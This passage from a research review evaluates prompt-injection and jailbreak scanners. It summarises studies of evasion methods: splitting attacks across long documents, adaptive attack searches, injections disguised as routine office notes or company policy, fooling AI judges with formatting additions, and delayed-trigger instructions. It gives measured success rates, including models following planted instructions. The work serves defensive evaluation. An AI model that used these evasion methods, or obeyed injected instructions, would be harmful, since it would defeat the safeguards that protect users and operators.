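| Replaced symbols | 12.2% | 12.7% | yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% | yes |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% | yes |
| Informal rewriting | 30.7% | 10.7% | no |

The scanner performed worst on informal rewriting, which changes the wording itself but leaves text that any Russian speaker can read. This alteration was absent from the training data. For several of the other alterations, false alarms rose more than missed attacks. Users who type in capitals or forget to switch keyboards would notice those false alarms even if no attacker used the same alterations.

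Retraining can help a lot with a known alteration. An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, because its training examples used slightly different substitutions from the test. After the researchers corrected the examples and rebalanced the altered training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the correction may not explain the whole improvement. For injection scanners, the DeBERTa result in PIDS-Bench is similar, because that model's training data covered the disguises in the test.

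Oblakov and colleagues tried six successive additions to the training data and one change of training objective. When a change made the scanner catch more altered harmful requests, it also tended to make it flag more altered harmless ones, and vice versa. They kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters, so they couldn't tell whether a larger model would avoid this trade-off. Normalization has an advantage here because it can remove a simple disguise without training the scanner to associate unusual spelling with harm.

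### Text longer than the scanner can read

A scanner that reads a document in segments and takes the highest score can miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 512-token segments. They spread each attack through harmless filler so that every segment contained only a little of it.

The padding tests used only attacks that each scanner had flagged in their short form, so attacks it already missed don't inflate the results. This left 1,311 of 5,000 attacks for Protect AI's encoder, 1,266 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 890 for the smaller one. These three scanners each missed roughly three quarters or more of the attacks without any padding. Granite Guardian, IBM's toxicity scanner, had flagged 1,510 of 10,000 toxicity prompts.

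With the attacks spread most thinly, these shares of the documents passed:

| Scanner | Meaningless filler, attack grouped within segments | Meaningless filler, attack scattered | Ordinary prose, attack scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's encoder, version 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 9% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian, 125 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

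Protect AI's encoder was unaffected by meaningless filler but failed when the filler was readable prose. *Confidently Wrong* found the same effect with unsplit instructions. It tested harmless-sounding instructions placed in 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. The encoder's average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the content of the surrounding text mattered much more than its length. Scanning each sentence separately might reduce this effect, but not when the attack is split across sentences.

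Overlapping segments helped only when the parts of the attack stayed close together. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, overlap lowered the evasion rate of grouped attacks from 60.5% to 49.5% when the attack was spread thinly, and from 35.8% to 27.3% when each segment contained more of it. When the parts were scattered, more than 99% of attacks still passed, because overlap puts each passage in more than one segment but no segment contains enough of the attack.

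Zhou and colleagues propose adding up weak signals from neighbouring segments. They first measured how high scores get in long harmless documents and chose 0.109 as the background level. The rule then works like this:

excess = max(0, segment score − 0.109)

document score = highest total excess in any run of two or more consecutive segments that all score above 0.109

In one example, three neighbouring segments scored 0.318, 0.322 and 0.316. None reached the threshold of 0.5, so the ordinary scanner passed the document. The new rule adds up the segments' excesses, which total 0.628, and flags the document.

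The rule was demonstrated only on this attack, and it probably wouldn't catch many of the others. In most of the successful attacks listed against the same scanner, the highest segment score was below 0.07, which is under the background level, so the rule would ignore those segments. With a lower background level, the rule would catch more attacks but would also add up more random variation in harmless documents.

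Some of these attacks would fail after passing the scanner. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of the documents to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which identified the hidden request every time, sometimes by refusing it. They also tried six attacks on two models with weak safety training and got useful or partly useful answers. Neither test measures how often attacks succeed in a typical application.

A scanner with a longer context window would process more of the attack at once, but might still miss it. In one test by Oblakov and colleagues, HiveTraceGuard-Pro labelled a harmful request safe when about 80,000 tokens of filler surrounded it. That was about twice the 40,960 tokens for which they had checked that the model runs properly.

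The strictest solution is to give the model only text that the scanner has read in a single pass. With a 512-token scanner, the model would get roughly a page at a time, which rules out most work with long documents. Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the scanner collects the most suspicious fragments from the whole document and rereads them together. They didn't test it, and it would work only if the first scan scored the harmful fragments higher than the filler.

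## Attackers who adapt to the scanner

Most of the evasion experiments so far altered text in ways the researchers had chosen in advance and counted how many attacks got through. Fixed test sets like these don't account for a determined attacker, who can study a failed attempt, change the text and try again.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tested 21 scenarios in which one language model attacked another. The attacking model could read the defender's earlier responses, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so even an adaptive test can miss many attacks if it uses a single attacker.

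### Repeated attempts

An attacker who learns nothing still gains from trying again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, 15 attempts give 14%. Persistence alone could therefore explain much of the rise that Jain and colleagues measured.

Two published results for Anthropic's Claude models can be compared with the formula. Both come from prompt-injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the figures for Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for Opus 4.5.

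| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts: measured | 10 attempts: formula | 100 attempts: measured | 100 attempts: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | not given | 1.0% | 5–6% | 9.5% |

The formula fails badly for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. For Opus 4.7, rounding could explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give 5.4% after 100 attempts.

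Attempts aren't independent, mainly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.1%, but the rate after 100 attempts is 10% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or 6.3%. More attempts can't raise it above 10%. Attempts also resemble one another, and the same text will often get the same result again. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a colleague tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into a coding agent, and the agent sent out the stolen credentials in 24 of 25 repeats.

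Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, so an operator who wants to know the risk from 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts.

It isn't clear how much a scanner contributed to the Opus 4.7 result. Anthropic credits its defences in the "model layer", which covers system prompts, classifiers, probes and changes to training, but doesn't specify which were active in the test. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though they may include more than a scanner. The models have also improved. On another Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell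 from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Automated search against four scanners

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how scanners perform against attackers who adapt to them. It reports attacks on twelve published defences, including four scanners: Protect AI's encoder, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the work, which also appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

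The scanner tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in agents' tool results. One language model wrote the instructions, and another graded each attempt from 1 to 10 by how close it came to the attacker's goal. The first model then used the grade, the agent's response, and the scanner's verdict and confidence score to improve its most promising texts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

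The table shows the results with either Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Scanner | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts needed, Gemini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
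| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

A search counts as successful if it finds at least one text that gets past the scanner and makes the agent do what the attacker wants. The 90% for Protect AI is therefore the share of scenarios in which the search found such a text, not the share of texts that worked.

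With PIGuard in place, the fixed attack failed in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 71%. GPT-5 Mini shows even more clearly how testing with a fixed attack can mislead. Without any scanner, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded in three quarters of scenarios.

The scanners slowed the search down. With Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 21 to 46 attempts, compared with 13 without a scanner. But Prompt Guard 2 did not change the success rate with GPT-5 Mini. The measured success rate with that model was higher with Protect AI's scanner than without one, probably because the two figures cover different scenarios. The scanner sometimes redacted the secret the attacker was trying to steal, and the researchers left out tasks where this made success impossible.

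Protect AI's scanner and PIGuard each cut the share of legitimate tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. An operator would probably have to raise the threshold to make either one usable, which could remove some of the protection shown in the table. Prompt Guard 2 hardly interfered with the agent's work but gave little protection.

### Attacks that read like office notes

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes and didn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions. They presented the attacker's request as company policy, or as a routine step the agent had to finish before answering the user. A real calendar entry or shared document could contain similar sentences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the scanners couldn't flag such texts without many more false alarms, especially since the scanners classify each text out of context.

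A scanner such as Prompt Guard 2, which is trained on explicit overrides, has little to detect in these notes. They work without disguised text, so normalizing characters or decoding the text wouldn't help.

The attacker in these experiments had unusually good access. Someone who plants instructions in an email normally gets no confidence score back, can't watch the agent work and may have only one chance. The researchers deliberately assumed a strong attacker, as is usual in security, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take.

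Hiding a scanner's score from attackers would give only limited protection. Anyone can download Protect AI's scanner, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard and practise on a private copy. Hackett and colleagues evaded Azure's scanner without seeing its score, by using word rankings from an open scanner. Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. They tested MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, their search for attacks succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

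Human attackers did well with less information than the automated search had. The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which entrants wrote planted instructions by hand. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but weren't told which defences were in place. The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Among the participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

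The contest is less useful for measuring how much a scanner helps. In one travel scenario, 12.8% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini without a scanner and 32.5% succeeded with Protect AI's scanner in place. The scanner is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed in skill and effort, and they may have reused texts that had already worked, which would raise the success rate in the challenges they tried later.

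### Training against the attacker

One response is to train the scanner on the attacks that a search finds. DataSentinel, the known-answer test that asks a model to repeat a secret string, already used a similar approach, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues broke this scanner with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an attacking model's weights to favour texts that score well. A text scored well if it left the secret string intact and made the application's model do the attacker's task. Early attempts failed, but partway through training the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them.

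The attacker tried to turn a request to judge a text's sentiment into a request to identify spam, or the reverse. The resulting attacks redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it. The application's model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. This attacker knew DataSentinel's design and could measure how likely the testing model was to repeat the string, so the result applies to a well-informed attacker.

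Language models used as scanners have a similar problem. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines these models, which it calls AI judges. Unit 42 built a program that searches for short additions to the text that narrow the gap between the judge's scores for "block" and "allow" until the verdict changes. The additions were ordinary formatting marks and structural phrases, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to detect them.

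Unit 42 reports a 99% success rate against several widely used types of model, including some with more than 70 billion parameters. It doesn't give results for each model or the number of attempts, so the figure is hard to interpret. Unit 42 says the program interacts with the judge as a user would, but measuring the gap requires token scores that many services don't return. An earlier paper on the same program, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), illustrates the attack with a judge that accepts a wrong answer to a maths problem. Such a judge may be easier or harder to fool than one that enforces a safety policy.

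Unit 42 also claims that retraining a judge on the additions the program found can cut the success rate from about 99% to near zero. This is plausible for those additions, but Unit 42 doesn't report running the search again on the retrained judge, which would be a harder test. The company sells products for securing AI systems.

Experience with other defences gives some reason for doubt. Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to resist injections. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it included a fresh search for attacks at every step, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. DataSentinel's training did include a search, but that search evidently didn't find the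 redefined tasks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that a scanner can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes scanners that look for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

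A language model uses these rules to write harmful and harmless training examples. The researchers add translations, paraphrases, known types of jailbreak and new attacks that another model generates. One scanner checks the user's request. A second scores the answer at every token, so users can read the answer as the model writes it, and stops the answer as soon as the score is too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get ten questions answered. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

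The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. With it, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreaks that were not in the scanners' training data, compared with 14% without scanners. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the 95% comes from an automated test, and the thousands of hours of human effort went into attacking the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

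Attackers later got past first-generation classifiers by splitting up harmful requests or disguising the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two of these tricks to science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Attackers therefore have less reason to trust answers they get this way.

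The 2026 system scores the answer together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. It also uses two stages to save money. A linear probe on the protected model's activations monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines the two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid attackers and eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

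| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer scored together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refused 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals for the 2025 version. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system with two language models, using automated tools and substantial effort.

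The tests found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems precisely. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if vulnerabilities occurred at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than the others.

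These results are consistent with those for injection scanners because the tasks are very different. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever requests them, so a scanner can look for that content, but the action requested in an injection may be as ordinary as sending an email. The standard for success was also much higher in Anthropic's tests. An AgentDojo attacker had to cause only one unwanted action, whereas Anthropic's participants had to get detailed answers to most of a set of questions. Some participants extracted harmful information without meeting that standard. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it paid outsiders to break it.

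### Stacking scanners

If one scanner isn't enough, an operator can run two and block any text that either one flags. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each scanner misses 100 of the same 1,000 attacks.

| Relationship between the scanners' mistakes | Attacks missed by both | Joint miss rate |
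|---|---|---|
| They never miss the same attack | 0 | 0% |
| Their mistakes are independent | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 50 | 5% |
| They miss exactly the same attacks | 100 | 10% |

Multiplying 10% by 10% to get 1% is correct only in the independent case. For two scanners with these miss rates, the general result is:

joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.09 × r

where r is the correlation between their misses. Even a correlation of 0.2 would nearly triple the joint miss rate, from 1% to 2.8%. Scanners that share a base model or training data are likely to have correlated mistakes, so buying the same kind of scanner from two vendors may add little.

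Two scanners work better together when their designs differ. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate language model were less correlated than those of two language models. Averaging the probe's score with the language model's also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate scanner with 4 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favours the combinations, because the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same conversations that they used to test it.

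An adaptive attacker can make the scanners' mistakes more correlated. On a fixed set of attacks, the second scanner might catch 90% of what the first one misses. But an attacker who gets feedback from the whole system will keep searching until a text passes both. A note that looks like normal office business may pass every scanner that judges wording. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked against combinations of defences, but they give no success rates. They still consider scanners useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

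Stacking also adds false alarms. If each of two scanners flags 1% of harmless texts, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%, or 1.99% if their false alarms are independent. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would usually have to raise the threshold of at least one scanner, which would make that scanner miss more attacks.

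## Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved content

In an indirect injection, the hostile instruction is usually a sentence or two inside a document that the user wants the model to read. The user doesn't have to do anything careless. EchoLeak, for example, an attack on a production assistant, didn't require a click. In Fomin's comparison, three existing scanners caught only 7% to 37% of the instructions hidden in emails, code or tables.

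### Short attacks in long documents

The first difficulty is that planted instructions are short compared with the text around them. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the median planted instruction had about 20 words and the median harmless text about 120. When an instruction of that length is placed in a text of that length, about six sevenths of what the scanner reads is harmless. The harmless share is usually even larger in reports and web pages, most of which are far longer than 120 words.

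*LongPIBench* (2026) isolates the effect of text length with an assistant that reviews scientific papers. The attack and the model stayed the same, but the assistant received only the abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the full paper. Defences that worked on the short version let more attacks succeed as the harmless text grew. Cutting the papers into segments didn't solve the problem, since no scanner balanced misses and false alarms well across the segment sizes.

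### One sentence, two tasks

Even a scanner that finds the right sentence may not be able to tell whether that sentence is an attack. Suppose a supplier's note to the shop includes the sentence "Convert all prices to euros".

| What the user asks the assistant | Status of the sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Update our catalogue as the supplier's note asks" | part of the task | pass |
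| "List the products that the note mentions" | an attempt to start a different task | flag |

A scanner that reads only the note gives it the same score in both cases. If a test set contained only such pairs, the scanner's detection rate would equal its false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under its ROC curve would be 0.5. More training data or a larger model couldn't change that, because the information that distinguishes the two cases isn't in the note.

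A scanner that also reads the user's request could get both cases right, but the request isn't always enough to identify an attack. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on it, paying the wrong account looks like what the user wanted.

### False alarms that stop an agent

Agents mostly read tool results, such as calendar entries and lists of transactions, which look different from the prompts in most test sets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen scanners on this kind of text. Liu ran the correct tool calls that AgentDojo provides for each task, without using a language model, and collected 339 results from 97 tasks. The data contained no planted instructions, so all the results were certain to be harmless.

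Liu planted AgentDojo's standard attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled a result as injected if it differed from its clean version. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some injected results, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats a result. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

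The first two columns of figures below use each scanner's default threshold. The other three use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. A task counts as blocked if the scanner flags at least one of its harmless tool results.

| Scanner | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
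|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A false-positive rate of 30% per result means false alarms in a much larger share of tasks, since an agent often needs several results to finish one. In one false alarm, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a plainly harmless message from a banking tool confirming that it had updated a password.

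These figures count the tasks a scanner would have interrupted, and no agent attempted them. But they are consistent with the live tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which Protect AI's scanner and PIGuard stopped an agent from finishing many of its tasks and Prompt Guard 2 hardly interfered.

A scanner's false alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't predict its rate on tool results. Protect AI's scanner flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless tool results in τ-bench. An operator who tested it only on emails would expect very few false alarms.

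Liu also measured how well one test predicts another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

correlation = (pairs of scanners in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation between scanners' false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so a scanner that raised many false alarms on one usually did so on the other. For detection at a 1% false-positive rate, the correlation was only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. Knowing which scanner was better on BIPIA was therefore almost no help in predicting which would be better on AgentDojo.

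The training data explains some of this. PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA is less impressive because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on text of the same form seems to have been what mattered. Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs scanner's training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on inputs like those an agent reads, and it did best on both agent benchmarks.

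Its perfect score on τ-bench was against a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might still get past it. Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds for this reason. Liu also chose each threshold using the harmless texts from the test itself, which slightly favours every scanner.

### Posts, pop-ups and form fields

Web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf, read text that almost anyone can write. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether general injection scanners could protect such agents. They collected 991 malicious texts from five published attacks and 2,707 harmless ones of similar kinds. Two annotators found that about 39% of the malicious texts contained no explicit instruction.

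One of their scanners, PromptArmor, asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The table compares its detection rates with those of two scanners described earlier.

| Malicious text | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page element collecting personal data, with an instruction | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Page element collecting personal data, without an instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
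| Pop-up or other page text (VPI attack) | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Pop-up with extra text around the instruction (Pop-up attack) | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Forum post or issue report | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Email or chat message | 55% | 39% | 0% |
| Image caption with an instruction | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Image caption without an instruction | 0% | 0% | 8% |

A scanner that looks for instructions can hardly detect an attack that contains none. An attacker can steal data with a form field that asks for an address, without telling the agent to ignore anything. The form is harmful because of who receives the data, and its text may be the same as on an honest checkout page.

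The results in the two pop-up rows differ because they come from different attacks. In one, the attacker surrounds the instruction with other text, which defeated all three scanners. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge screenshots of the pages instead, it caught 75% of these pop-ups but none of the attacks that changed pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

The researchers combined all the text scanners, flagging any text that at least one of them flagged. This wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages in that set had 6.7 such texts on average, so the researchers estimate that about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

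Training on examples of a web attack improved detection of only that attack. A simple classifier on text embeddings at first caught none of the malicious forum posts. After training on other examples of the same attack, it caught 90% of them but still none of the other attacks. The researchers also rewrote the malicious posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The 70% starting point is uncertain because the rate on these posts was 61% in the main comparison. The researchers tested only the scanner and didn't measure how often an agent obeyed the rewritten posts.

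### Instructions that help with the task

Some instructions in tool results are supposed to be there. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns advice to simplify long sentences or use the active voice. The advice is an instruction, and following it is what the user wants. Their scanner therefore sorts tool results into three classes instead of two:

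- misaligned: contains an instruction that would replace or contradict the user's task
- aligned: contains an instruction that fits the user's task
- no instruction: contains only information

AlignSentinel reads the attention weights of the model it protects. For each pair of one token from the tool result and one from the user's request, it records how much attention every head in every layer pays from the first to the second. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that gives 1,024 numbers per pair. The simpler version averages these lists over all the pairs:

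average = (1 / (n × m)) × sum of the lists for all pairs

where n is the number of tokens in the tool result and m the number in the request. A small neural network then assigns one of the three classes. Attention Tracker, by contrast, uses only a few selected heads.

Averaging first can hide a short injection in a long document. If a tool result has 500 tokens and the injection has 25, only 5% of the pairs involve the injection. The better version first passes each list through part of the network, which lets it detect unusual pairs before averaging dilutes them.

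Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark with ten agents in each of eight areas, such as coding and shopping. They trained the scanner on eight agents per area and tested it on the other two. These are the results for indirect injection, averaged over the eight areas:

| Scanner | Uses the user's request | Harmless results flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, better version | yes | 0.0% | 0.1% |
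| TaskTracker | yes | 19.9% | 24.3% |
| Attention Tracker | yes | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| DeBERTa trained on the same data | no | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| DataSentinel | no | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | no | 0.0% | 88.9% |

Another summary in the paper gives AlignSentinel error rates of 1% and 2%, which are still very low. DeBERTa, an ordinary classifier given only the tool result, missed no more than 5% of injections in six of the eight areas and 17% in the other two. This result is more informative, because a classifier that isn't given the request should be unable to judge cases where the right verdict depends on it.

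The likely reason is how the researchers built the benchmark. They paired each request with several tool results, some harmless and some malicious, but didn't systematically pair the same tool result with different requests. Many of the malicious instructions would look suspicious whatever the user had asked. The test contains few cases like the supplier's note, so it can't measure how much knowing the user's request helps in such cases.

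In the tests of direct injection, the scanner had to decide whether a user's message agreed with the developer's instructions or contradicted them, which is hard to judge from the message alone. The DeBERTa classifier missed 17% of injections on average and 72% in teaching, and it flagged 13% of harmless messages. The better version of AlignSentinel had error rates of at most 1% in every area.

The scanner did somewhat worse on other researchers' tests. On one set of direct injections, the better version missed 4% to 10%, depending on the model whose attention it read. On another benchmark, the simpler version flagged up to 15% of harmless texts. Jia and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which an algorithm altered each injection to fool both the model and the scanner. The scanner's miss rate rose from 0% to 5–8%, and the altered injections worked on the unprotected models less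 than half as often as before. That is encouraging, but the algorithm ran for only 50 steps per text, and Nasr and colleagues needed much longer searches to break some of their targets.

### Giving the scanner the user's request

Showing a scanner the user's request doesn't necessarily make it better. Besides the fifteen scanners, Liu tested two general language models as judges. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

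| Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, with the request | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the request | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version, document only | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs, document only | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

On AgentDojo, the judges did far better than PIGuard or Protect AI's scanner, but worse than Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller model that isn't given the request. AgentDojo's attacks are quite blatant, so a scanner can recognise many of them from their wording. The judges and scanners also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including the request.

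The low scores on BIPIA probably have to do with what the judge is asked to look for. Some BIPIA attacks only change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reverse the text. A judge that looks for a new task may not flag these attacks.

Sheltron comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it can run with or without the request. Adding the request made it worse. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 9.0% of AgentDojo's attacks instead of 20.1%, and 65.4% of τ-bench's instead of 95.2%. At its default threshold, it flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench results, up from 4.4%. Its developers don't document this use, so they may never have trained it to compare a request with a tool result, which could explain the worse results.

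A scanner needs the user's request as well as the document when the same text is legitimate for one user and hostile for another. The available tests contain few such cases, so they provide only patchy evidence that using the request helps in practice. A better test would include many cases like the supplier's note, pairing each document with some requests that make its instructions legitimate and others that don't.

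Some defences remove the suspicious text instead of blocking the whole document. *SpanGuard* (2026) lists one called DataFilter, which uses the user's query when removing malicious instructions from retrieved text. This could allow many tasks to continue that false alarms would otherwise stop. However, *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an instruction either by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out, and the usual tests don't distinguish between the two. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter that contains the sentence "Please reply by Friday". If the filter deletes that sentence, the assistant appears secure, but the user never learns about the deadline.

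### Instructions that wait

Most planted instructions take effect as soon as the model reads them. Szczepaniak and colleagues studied ones that take effect only when a stated condition is met later in the conversation, such as the user writing a polite closing remark. This lets the attacker choose a moment when the user is unlikely to be paying attention.

They first tested whether delaying an attack helps it succeed against the model itself. They wrote 896 pairs of attacks, one immediate and one delayed, and ran both in AgentDojo with seven models. The attacks in each pair had the same goal and surrounding document. An attack counted as successful if the model made the harmful tool call.

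| Model | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

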